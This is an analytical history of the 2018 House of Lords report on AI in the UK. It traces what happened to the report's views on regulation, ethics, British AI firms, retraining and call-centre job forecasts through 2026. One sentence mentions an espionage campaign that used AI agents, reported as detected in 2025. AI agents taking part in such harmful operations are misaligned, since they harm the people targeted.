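# The House of Lords report "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?" (2018) and how its expectations fared

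## The 2017–18 inquiry and the kinds of forecast it made

*AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* is a 181-page report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published on 16 April 2018. It examines how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect British work, business, public services and law. The committee thought Britain was well placed to be among the world's leaders in developing AI. It expected the technology to disrupt jobs, advised against a general AI law for the time being, and considered the real risks far more mundane than superintelligence (machines whose cognitive abilities far surpass those of people). More than eight years later, these expectations can be compared with events, but judging them fairly requires knowing who sat on the committee, what evidence it heard, and which of the report's predictions were its own.

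### A temporary committee and its evidence

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. Its select committees are small groups of members, usually from several parties, whom the House appoints to investigate a subject and report back. A committee can call for witnesses and documents, take on specialist advisers and travel. It cannot make law or oblige ministers to follow its advice, and its power to summon people is limited. Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, the chamber's manual of procedure, a formal summons is a last resort, and nobody outside UK jurisdiction has to attend. Committees cannot compel ministers to attend either, according to *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In practice they depend on goodwill and on people's concern for their reputations.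 The government has, however, undertaken to answer each report in writing, within two months if possible.

The AI committee was "ad hoc", the Lords' term at the time for a committee appointed for a single task. Its order of appointment, recorded in Hansard's *Thursday 29th June 2017* (2017), part of the official record of debates, required it to examine the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI and to report, with recommendations, by 31 March 2018. The committee ceased to exist on the day its report was published, according to its old page on the UK Parliament website, so it could not later revise its views. Hansard's *Wednesday 25th May 2022* (2022) records that the follow-up in December 2020 came from the Liaison Committee, a permanent body that oversees the chamber's committee work.

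Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee of thirteen, which also included the Conservative Lord Holmes of Richmond, Labour's Lord Hollick and the Bishop of Oxford. Some members had business interests close to the subject, which the committee listed in an appendix. Clement-Jones was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper, Hollick was a director and shareholder of the engineering company Honeywell, and Lord Levene was the chairman of General Dynamics UK, a defence contractor. A data science company taught members how to program a neural network. According to Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018), Clement-Jones later told the House that the inquiry had ended with "a fair few lively meetings" but also a high degree of unanimity.

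The committee asked itself and its witnesses five questions: how AI affects people's everyday lives and how that will change; what opportunities it offers the United Kingdom; what the risks are and how the country can avoid them; how to engage the public responsibly; and what ethical issues arise. The report contains so many forecasts because the public call for evidence of 19 July 2017 also asked for them directly. It invited people to say how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and whether the excitement about it was warranted.

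The committee received 223 written submissions, which were supposed to be no longer than six sides each. It then heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. On 13 September that year, eight members visited DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company in London, where they met its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman and watched a demonstration of an algorithm that had taught itself to play the arcade game Breakout. Their hosts described the goal of building a general-purpose learning machine that could adapt to any task. They also said that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend what systems it might lead to.

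Six committee members spent 16 November in Cambridge. Christopher Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory there, told them that AI was overhyped, though he thought software development was at a transformational moment. They saw two start-ups, one building decision-making software and one looking for new uses of existing drugs. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university research group, academics told them that nobody had good ways to measure the various forms of intelligence, or benchmarks for the progress of projects like DeepMind's Go-playing program.

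The inquiry is a good record of what British companies, academics and campaigners believed in the autumn of 2017, but a much weaker basis for prediction, since the systems whose effects people were guessing at had hardly spread yet. In the debate on the report, recorded in Hansard, Hollick conceded that on AI's economic impact "there is as yet no substantive body of evidence to guide us."

Two government documents appeared during the hearings. The Hall-Pesenti Review, chaired for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, was published on 15 October 2017 with 18 recommendations for making Britain the best place in the world to build an AI business. The Industrial Strategy, a white paper on raising productivity, followed on 27 November. It made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" and announced several new public bodies, including the AI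 Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The committee addressed much of its advice to these bodies before they had done anything it could assess.

### What the committee meant by AI

AI has no generally agreed definition, and witnesses offered dozens. The committee used the one in the Industrial Strategy, which covers technologies able to "perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising speech or translating. The committee added only that AI systems at the time could usually learn or adapt.

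Within its definition of AI, the committee distinguished narrow AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI performs a limited range of specific tasks, perhaps better than people do. AGI is a machine that has, or convincingly simulates, the full range of human intellectual abilities, and may go beyond them. Unless the committee stated otherwise, "AI" in the 2018 report means narrow AI. The committee chose this meaning because it thought narrow systems had made the recent progress and would probably matter most to people's lives, whereas AGI had seen "little to no progress". It based that judgement on written evidence from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge.

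So when the committee wrote about AI in offices, hospitals or courts, it had in mind systems that each do a few things well. It had no name for a system that could handle many unrelated tasks but not everything a person can do, which would be too broad to count as narrow AI and not general enough to count as AGI. The omission was reasonable in 2018, but it makes some of the report's statements awkward to apply to later systems.

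Most of the excitement at the time was about deep learning, a form of machine learning. Machine-learning programs improve from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Deep learning uses neural networks made of many layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. The committee credited deep learning's rise to more data, more computing power and better algorithms. It still chose to write about "AI" rather than "machine learning", partly because the public knew the term "AI" but mostly because it thought AI was a broad field that machine learning might not always dominate.

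### Lighthill, Alvey and the lesson of caution

That doubt had a history behind it. The committee commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a PhD student at King's College London, to study what earlier British governments had done about AI, and printed her findings as an appendix. Its own opening chapter tells a shorter version, which starts with the enthusiasm of the 1960s, when some experts claimed that researchers would solve the problem of machine intelligence "within a generation". (A footnote warns that later accounts have exaggerated how common such claims were.)

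By the early 1970s AI researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were quarrelling, and the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the work, asked Sir James Lighthill to examine the field. Lighthill was a professor but not an AI specialist. His 1973 report divided AI into three parts: advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and what he called "robot-building". He supported the first two and was scathing about much of the rest. He doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose intelligent system in the twentieth century, if ever, and expected little of significance from AI research in the following 25 years. Leading British researchers disputed both his categories and his conclusions. The Lords committee wrote that it was not clear whether his report had led to cuts, though people in the field often blame Lighthill for the loss of funding and confidence now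 known as the first "AI winter".

Ten years later the government took the opposite approach. In response to Japan's national project to build a new kind of intelligent computer, it launched the Alvey Programme in 1983, a five-year collaboration between government, universities and industry in information technology, including AI. The programme cost £350 million, more than £1 billion in 2018 money, of which the state paid £200 million. It enlarged the research community but failed in its main aim of making British computing firms more competitive. Its directors had projected that the country's trade deficit in information technology would reach £1 billion by 1990, but the deficit passed that figure in 1984.

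Agredo Montealegre found that the people involved in Alvey had never agreed on how long it would last. Its managers assumed that a second programme would follow and set up some projects that made sense only over ten years. Ministers thought they were paying for a single five-year programme, and both sides were disappointed. She recommended that future programmes state their short-term and long-term objectives explicitly at the outset, and regretted that nobody had later examined what Alvey achieved in the long run.

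A second AI winter began at the end of the 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by following hand-written rules, but found that they were expensive to update and tended to become less accurate as the rules multiplied. DARPA, the US defence research agency and one of the country's main funders of AI, cut its spending on the field by a third between 1987 and 1989.

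These cycles made the committee cautious. It believed that interest and investment would probably last this time, because companies were already selling products and services that used AI, but it did not expect the excitement of 2018 to continue indefinitely. The history partly supports this caution. Both slumps followed promises that researchers could not keep in time, and the committee had many large promises before it. But it had also noticed the main difference from 1973, which was that AI now earned money. Past changes in funding and enthusiasm are also little help in estimating how capable the next generation of systems will be.

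Lighthill at least put dates on his doubts, so anyone can check them. Agredo Montealegre called his assessments "arguably prescient", and Lighthill was right about general-purpose machines, since none existed by the end of the century. His 25-year prediction looks weaker because, according to the committee's own history, AI was reading number plates and searching company databases for patterns by the 1990s.

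### Telling the forecasts apart

Few of the claims in the 2018 report are as easy to check as Lighthill's. The report makes statements about the future throughout, which differ in who made them and in what would prove them wrong.

Nearly all the dated forecasts come from witnesses or from other people's studies. For example, a call-centre company told the committee that its industry would need around 40% fewer people to deal with customers by 2020. A forecast like this can prove clearly wrong, but the error would be the company's rather than the committee's.

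The committee said which way it expected things to go, but seldom when. It wrote that AI would disrupt a wide range of jobs "over the coming decades" and put both blue-collar and white-collar work at risk, but it did not say how many jobs or in which decade. One can ask whether events have moved in that direction and whether the policies the committee based on this expectation were sensible, but many different outcomes would fit such a loose forecast. The committee came closest to a timetable of its own in the short story that opens the report, which imagines a day full of AI. In the story, a politician claims that someone has copied her face into a damaging video, and a bank's telephone agent turns out to be software with a human-sounding voice. The committee wrote that everything in the story was either already in use or would be available "imminently".

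Then there are recommendations with deadlines. The committee urged the National Health Service to digitise its records by 2022, asked the government to settle on a new definition of autonomous weapons within eight months, and wanted a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. These are requests. If the health service missed its date, that reflects on the health service and on ministers, and it leaves open whether the advice was good. (A committee can still deserve blame for a target that nobody could have met.)

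The witnesses' forecasts quoted in the report are not necessarily the committee's own. Under House of Lords procedure, a report consists of the text that a majority of the committee agrees, working from the chairman's draft. Members who agree to a paragraph quoting a witness agree that the witness said it, but they need not believe it. On jobs they could hardly have believed every forecast, because the same few pages cite businesses that expected a moderate or even positive effect and think tanks that expected severe disruption. The committee itself concluded that forecasts of jobs lost and created were "inevitably speculative", and it declined to rely on the call-centre figure. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute that figure to the committee, or to credit the committee with whichever witness's forecast later proved right.

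The 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations near the end of the report are the most reliable guide to the committee's own views, but it also stated views elsewhere. The sentence about "little to no progress" towards AGI rests on a single witness, but the committee asserted it in its own name and is responsible for it. Agredo Montealegre's appendix is her own work, although the committee said that it had informed the recommendations. The notes of the visits mostly record what the hosts thought. For example, DeepMind told the visiting members that it expected AI to assist people in their work, not replace them, but six months later the same members concluded that many jobs would disappear.

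## Regulation and Britain's place in AI, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 report's advice on investment, ethics and law forms a single argument, which starts from the committee's view that Britain could not match American spending on AI. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited Goldman Sachs estimates that, between early 2012 and mid-2016, the United States had invested about $18.2 billion in AI, China $2.6 billion and Britain $850 million. Britain ranked third in the world, but the American total was more than 21 times as large. In paragraph 398, the committee called vague statements about Britain "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful". It preferred the examples of Germany, which was concentrating on AI for manufacturing, and Canada, which was trying to win researchers back from the United States.

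This seems inconsistent with the report's summary, which described Britain as "in a strong position to be among the world leaders" in developing AI this century. On a charitable reading the two passages are compatible, since the committee objected mainly to the vagueness and wanted ministers to decide what Britain would lead in. But the summary is about developing AI, not about ethics, and ministers could quote it to promote Britain's standing in the field.

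The committee also worried that Britain was not keeping the companies it produced. DeepMind had been sold to Google, VocalIQ to Apple, SwiftKey to Microsoft and Magic Pony to Twitter. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, took these sales as a sign that British investors encouraged founders to sell too early. Witnesses disagreed about whether money was the problem. Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist, saw no shortage of capital at any stage of a company's life, while David Barber of University College London said that many British start-ups had succeeded only after going to Silicon Valley for investment. The committee decided that companies lacked money to expand, and asked the government to reserve part of a £2.5 billion public investment fund for them.

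### Ethics as a speciality

The committee saw ethics as a better field for a country with less to spend. It expected little ethical leadership from the United States, where a few companies dominated AI and the administration of the day seemed uninterested, or from China, which showed few signs of wanting to limit the state's use of the technology. Britain had good computer science and humanities departments, prominent law firms, a financial technology industry in which to test ideas, the BBC and a long diplomatic tradition. The committee wanted the country to use these strengths to become a "pioneer in ethical AI" and to steer others away from an arms race, beginning with the London summit.

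The committee itself recognised the weakness in this plan, warning that whatever Britain decided would be "for naught if the rest of the world moves in a different direction". Britain could lead on ethics only if other countries followed, and none of the assets the committee listed obliged them to do so.

At home, the plan centred on an AI Code, a voluntary code of ethics for companies and public bodies that develop or use AI. The committee suggested five principles:

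1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

An outside body, perhaps the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would check whether signatories followed the code and could withdraw its approval from those that did not. Parliament might later turn the code into law.

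Many companies already had their own principles, but the committee had reason to be suspicious of them. When it asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company ensured its staff followed them, he struggled to answer because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the committee that voluntary measures could not work because nobody had agreed on what was acceptable.

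### "At this stage"

The committee's witnesses fell into three camps on whether AI needed new law. The first thought existing law was enough. The trade body techUK, which represented more than 950 companies, said that concerns about AI were mostly about data, which data protection law already covered. Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, pointed out that Britain already had laws on faulty products and malicious computer code.

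Others wanted immediate action. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought delay would perpetuate injustice, because nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased. The law firm Bristows argued, on more commercial grounds, that strict rules help people trust a risky technology, as they had with aviation.

The remaining witnesses wanted regulation to proceed slowly. Kemp Little, another law firm, warned that a detailed law could be almost out of date by the time Parliament passed it, and Baker McKenzie recommended starting with ethical frameworks and self-regulation.

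The case for immediate legislation was weakened most by how few witnesses could tell the committee what a new law should contain. The objections were more specific. Professor Chris Reed thought that no single set of rules could suit every AI system, and Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey predicted that some companies would respond to a new law by no longer calling their software AI. Witnesses also disagreed about whether to create an AI regulator. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wanted one, but the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on similar issues, feared that it would overlap with all the existing regulators.

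The committee concluded in paragraph 386 that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", but did not say what would bring "this stage" to an end. It considered sector regulators best placed to decide what their own fields needed. It recommended that the Office for AI, a new government unit, work with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in existing law, and that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, advise on whether regulators had enough money.

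### The government's first answer

Ministers replied on 28 June in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) and agreed not to legislate. They promised a working group to identify where rules needed to adapt, a £10 million fund to help regulators try new approaches, and £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They did not take up the suggestion about the National Audit Office.

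On ethics they were vaguer. They remarked that many of the themes in the committee's report were not new, and said that the Centre would choose its projects after a public consultation. They did not promise a code, and no AI Code of the kind the committee had described followed. To the request for a London summit they replied by listing the new AI bodies and a support package worth up to £950 million, without saying whether they would hold one. (Britain did host a summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four years after the committee's date and mainly about the safety of the most capable models.)

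The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This is a far higher bar than the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires only that it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The committee thought the British wording made it hard for the country to take part in international debates and wanted a new definition within eight months, but the ministry replied that it had "no plans to change" the existing one.

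In *Shifting definitions* (2018), published a month later, the campaign group Article 36 nevertheless welcomed some flexibility in a new ministry paper and thought pressure from the committee had probably helped bring it about. By February 2021 the ministry had dropped the wording the committee disliked and accepted NATO's general definitions of autonomy, but it still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon for Britain to use in weapons negotiations.

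### The 2020 follow-up and the White Paper

The Liaison Committee published its follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December 2020, under a new procedure and with help from members of the original committee. The report's main conclusions were that the government needed to coordinate AI policy better and that it was time to move from deciding what the ethics were to building them into real systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

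The Liaison Committee wanted a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and to commission a five-year strategy. It asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish national standards, with one framework for developing AI ethically and another for using it. It repeated the 2018 report's conclusion that general rules could not "currently" deal with the challenges of AI and that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps. But it wanted the regulators' staff to have training first, and asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to prepare a course by July 2021.

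Ministers committed to little in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They said that several departments shared responsibility for AI and that they were considering a national strategy, which would address whether to create a Cabinet committee. A group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss training, and a course might follow. Ministers were still considering what the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should do, more than three years after announcing it.

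The national strategy appeared in September 2021, but the new bodies did not last. Ministers had intended to establish the Centre in law, and the Liaison Committee urged them to, but they never did. They disbanded the AI Council, a panel of outside experts, in 2023. Early in 2024 they absorbed the Office for AI into the technology department and renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Nine of the 2018 report's 74 conclusions and recommendations had concerned the Centre, so part of the committee's programme no longer had the institution meant to carry it out.

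By May 2022, Lord Clement-Jones had begun to want more law. Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) records that when he opened a debate on the follow-up report that month, he recalled the 2018 verdict against blanket regulation but said that "some horizontality", meaning rules that apply across sectors, now seemed necessary, especially on accountability and transparency. Another reason was that Britain would need to conform to some degree anyway with the AI Act the European Union was preparing, which would reach beyond the EU's borders. He also complained that public bodies had guidance on automated decisions but that nobody made them comply with it.

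Lord Parkinson, replying for the government, promised a White Paper on AI governance later that year. It appeared in March 2023 and set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply these principles, at first without any new law.

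The White Paper's principles overlap with the AI Code on fairness and on making systems understandable, but they omit the code's right to education and its ban on giving machines the power to hurt people. The committee wrote its code for companies and public bodies to sign, with an overseer who could remove them, whereas the White Paper's principles were guidance for regulators.

Members of another Lords inquiry soon examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and were less confident that regulators could cope. They called for some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, and for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

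### No general AI law by December 2026

Labour took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 Britain had no general AI law, and no government had introduced a bill for one. In 2023 and again in 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had sat on the 2018 committee, introduced his own bill to create a central AI authority, but it did not become law.

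In 2026 ministers at first gave much the same reasons for leaving AI to existing regulators as the committee had in 2018. In January Baroness Ritchie asked for a timetable for the promised legislation. Lord Leong offered none, and defended relying on existing regulators instead of adopting "a one-size-fits-all model" (Hansard, 2026). In June Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why the government had dropped its commitment to a cross-sector law. Baroness Lloyd answered that AI has a wide range of applications and that regulators understand their own sectors, so the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use (Hansard, 2026). The government had written to 19 regulators in January asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

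By autumn the government was less settled. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers who wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go. On 12 October the government said it would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). These might include reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

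The government then proposed a new clause for the bill that went further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the opinion site UnHerd, Smith (2026) wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would be considerable, but they would be part of a security law rather than general rules for AI.

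In December ministers again played down the idea of a dedicated law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), they wanted international agreement first and hoped to secure it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to those models if it passed such a law, and that he also opposed a legal duty to have them independently tested before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. The Labour MP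 Liam Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers all sectors. It bans some uses of AI, places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. This is very different on paper from Britain's approach, but the practical difference is smaller for now because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The Act also applies to British companies that sell AI in the EU.

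The government has partly done what the follow-up report advised on coordination. According to Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the prime minister has given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. There is now also a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce.

Clement-Jones has moved further towards regulation than the ministers he used to advise. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he spoke as a signatory to the AI Red Lines initiative, which calls for governments to agree on international limits that no AI system may cross. He was worried about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and cited a large espionage campaign using them that the American company Anthropic had detected in 2025. His position goes well beyond a voluntary code, but it does not contradict the 2018 report's verdict, which applied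 only "at this stage".

### Britain's position, and what light regulation did for it

There is little recent evidence on Britain's competitive position. In January 2026 Leong, a minister defending the government's record, told the Lords that the country was the third-largest destination for AI investment, behind the United States and China. The ranking does not show how far behind third place is. Britain was also third in the Goldman Sachs figures for 2012 to 2016, before any of the policies in question, so those policies can hardly have put it there.

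Britain's record on owning leading AI companies is weaker. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Reynolds conceded that Britain depends on the most advanced systems built in the United States. Britain's best claim to a share in frontier AI is DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, but Google has owned it since 2014. The committee's warning about early sales therefore looks justified. The government has since set up a Sovereign AI Unit, similar to the growth fund that the committee asked for in 2018, to turn British start-ups into "national AI champions". The unit's £500 million budget is smaller than the £650 million that Google reportedly paid for DeepMind.

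Light regulation arguably helped. Parliament would probably have written a 2018 law for narrow AI and had to rewrite it once chatbots arrived. Sector regulators can also take account of context. A witness told a later inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that a language model carries different risks when it writes poetry and when it recommends medical treatment. Voluntary cooperation has also given the state's AI Security Institute early access to American models, and officials fear a new regulator could endanger that access, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. None of this shows that companies invested in Britain because it had no AI law.

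Leaving AI to sector regulators arguably left gaps in the supervision of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, and each sector's regulator can supervise its use there, but none of them is responsible for how the developer built and tested it. The committee had narrow AI in mind and had little reason to foresee this. It did foresee that regulators would need more money and expertise, and in January 2026 the Conservative Lord Markham still complained that they were "constantly playing catch-up with AI".

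The argument for waiting has also changed. In 2018 hardly anyone could say what an AI law should contain, so it made sense to wait until someone could. By 2026 there were specific proposals, such as independent testing before release. Reynolds's main objection was that the companies were foreign and might withhold their models. Waiting will not remove that objection unless Britain builds comparable models or persuades other countries to adopt the same rules.

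## Jobs and productivity, 2018 to 2026

The committee was content to wait on regulation, but it wanted the government to act on jobs immediately. It expected AI to disrupt the labour market and hoped it would raise productivity (the output of goods and services per hour worked, per job or per worker). It thought Britain needed heavy public spending on training to manage the disruption and benefit from any rise in productivity. The forecasts of job losses available to it differed by a factor of five, partly because the forecasters were counting different things.

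### What "at risk" meant

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence noted that estimates of the share of jobs at risk of automation in developed economies like Britain's ranged from 10% to 50% over the next 10 to 20 years. The best-known high figure came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at risk. They scored whole occupations by having specialists judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations and using a statistical model to extend those judgements to about 700, then counted everyone working in an occupation with a high score. Jeremy Bowles applied their method to the European Union and got 54%.

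In 2016 economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scored tasks instead of whole occupations, because people with the same job title do different things. Suppose that 1,000 people work as bookkeepers and that software can do the core of bookkeeping. Scoring the occupation would count all 1,000 jobs as at risk. But if 800 of the bookkeepers also spend much of the week chasing late payers or advising managers, which the software cannot do, scoring tasks would count only 200. The OECD economists estimated that about 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at risk.

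Scoring tasks can still produce a high figure. John Hawksworth and Richard Berriman of the accountancy firm PwC used the OECD approach in 2017 and put up to 30% of UK jobs at "high risk" by the 2030s, with the share reaching 56% in transport and storage and 44% in wholesale and retail. They expected new jobs from economic growth to roughly offset the losses, so the 30% was not a forecast of unemployment. Readers could easily miss this distinction. On the day the committee published its report, the news site Verdict wrote that up to 50% of jobs were "set to be lost".

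Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of the professions, told the committee that predictions of job losses were "entirely unreliable" and that "there is no evidence from the future". Dividing a job into its present tasks assumes that machines will fit into the existing job, but employers have often reorganised jobs around new technology. If Susskind was right, even a job with a low score could disappear, because a company could reorganise its office so that it no longer needs a clerk without automating every task the clerk does.

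The committee added that employers do not automate everything they technically could. Its own forecast, that AI would disrupt both blue-collar and white-collar work over the coming decades, was unlikely to be wrong and carried less risk than its proposed remedy. Large changes in employment are normal over several decades. Manufacturing employed nearly 40% of British workers in 1901 and 9% in 2011. The prediction about office work was not new either, since Harold Wilson had speculated in 1963 that computers would hit the white-collar professions particularly hard.

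### The National Retraining Scheme

The government announced the National Retraining Scheme in its Autumn 2017 Budget to help adults learn new skills as the economy changed, "including as a result of automation". The committee thought the scheme could play an important role and wanted industry to match the public money. But Susskind had warned the committee that lorry drivers who lost their work to autonomous vehicles would rarely have the education to retrain as, say, software engineers.

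The scheme was to start with working adults aged 24 and over who had no degree and earned less than a certain wage, according to the government's page *National retraining scheme*. Ministers chose this group because it had less access to existing support and most needed to adapt. The scheme's first part was a website, Get Help to Retrain. Users entered their skills, and the site suggested training and other occupations and directed them to local vacancies.

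The website took two years to launch and never expanded beyond six trial areas. About 3,600 people used it, according to Camden (2020) in *Flagship retraining service scrapped after pilot flopped*, an article for the education newspaper FE Week. Nobody knows how many retrained, because the site did not collect contact details. For comparison, the think tank Future Advocacy had told the committee that semi-automated lorries posed a risk to an industry with 2.2 million employees. The Department for Education cancelled the tender for a national version in April 2020, closed the site on 11 November and merged the scheme into a new £2.5 billion National Skills Fund. The leftover money did not move to the new fund, and up to £80 million of the £100 million budget could return to the Treasury, according to Camden in *Up to £80m of unspent national retraining scheme cash on its way*.

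The department said the pandemic had forced it to refocus, but this is only part of the explanation. People close to the project told Camden that regional authorities had refused to join after hearing how the trials were going. London's authority said the pilot would not add value beyond its existing adult education. The committee did not run the scheme and is not to blame for its failure, but it had placed much of its hope for displaced workers in a programme that barely existed.

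### The 2020 follow-up on jobs and skills

The Lords returned to the subject in October 2020 at a hearing for the follow-up report, transcribed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Wendy Hall, who had co-led the government's 2017 AI review, said the forecasts had overestimated how fast jobs would disappear. She said some companies were "not even digital, let alone using AI", and managers found the technology hard to introduce. She was also worried about skills, because the new office jobs people talked about, such as checking data for bias, hardly existed yet.

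Michael Wooldridge, the computer scientist whose evidence the committee had relied on for its view of AGI, cited a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists, because software would soon read X-rays better. Wooldridge doubted that a single radiologist had lost a job to AI since then. He was much more pessimistic about the jobs of people who make simple decisions from a form or follow a script in a call centre, though he expected call centres to last another 10 to 20 years.

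Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist and Richard Susskind's son, thought the pandemic had increased the threat of automation to jobs. Machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate, and most losses of middle-skilled jobs in the United States had happened around recessions. He worried about what would happen when the government ended its wage subsidies, which at one point had covered up to 9.4 million workers.

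The follow-up report came closest to Wooldridge's view. According to UK Parliament, it concluded that AI "will not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant" but would change the nature of work. Wooldridge had used almost exactly these words at the hearing, and had added "but it will make people redundant." The Liaison Committee asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and their skills gaps, and wanted a national scheme to train people to work alongside AI. The committee published this advice five weeks after Get Help to Retrain closed.

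### The call-centre forecast

By then the first deadline in Contact Centre Systems Ltd's forecast was about to pass. The company had expected call-centre staff numbers to fall by 40% by 2020 and by a total of 70% by 2025. It started from 7,500 contact centres employing just under one million people, so its forecast implied the loss of almost 400,000 jobs by 2020 and almost 700,000 by 2025.

| Year | Forecast reduction | Jobs gone | Jobs left |
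|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | none | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2020 | 40% | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| 2025 | 70% | 700,000 | 300,000 |

The workforce would therefore halve between 2020 and 2025, shrinking by about 13% a year.

This forecast is difficult to check against employment figures because statisticians group people by occupation or by their employer's industry. They may count a bank's telephone staff as bank employees or as another kind of customer service worker. Statista's *Number of individuals employed in customer service occupations in the United Kingdom* gives about 109,000 people in call and contact centre occupations in 2019. The research company IBISWorld puts employment in the call-centre industry at 40,180 in 2025. Comparing either number with a million would make the forecast look very accurate, but only because the definitions are much narrower.

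IBISWorld estimates that employment in its narrowly defined industry fell by an average of 3.5% a year between 2020 and 2025, or about 16% over the five years, compared with the 50% fall the forecast required. Employment in centres run by banks, shops and government departments may have changed differently, but there is little sign that staff stopped answering calls. Live calls made up 63.4% of the contacts that UK centres received at the end of 2025, down from 67.8% ten years earlier, according to *Contact Centre Leaders say the same thing*. An older series in ContactBabel's *UK Contact Centres* (2025) shows the telephone's share falling from 73% in 2012 to 63% in 2022. The total number of calls may still have fallen, since these figures are only shares of all contacts.

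Rising pay is also evidence against a collapse in jobs. Average frontline salaries rose by more than 20% in the four years after 2022, according to the *CCMA Salary Guide for the Contact Centre Industry* (2026), although increases in the legal minimum wage probably account for part of that. None of these sources counts the million jobs the company originally cited, but together they make it very unlikely that 700,000 of them had disappeared by 2025. That loss would have equalled more than 2% of all employees in the country.

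The company may still prove right about the direction. In the summer of 2026 Centrica, which owns British Gas, announced about 1,300 job cuts over roughly two years, some 14% of its customer operations workforce. CXM's *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs With the Spectre of AI* reports that Centrica first insisted that AI had nothing to do with the cuts, then a month later mentioned the "targeted deployment of AI tools" in the same announcement as the cuts. The article also reports that the chief executive pointed to a 20% fall in customer calls, while the GMB union said the company was handing all 1,300 roles to chatbots. These explanations overlap if customers are calling less because a chatbot now answers them.

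### Employment in 2025 and 2026

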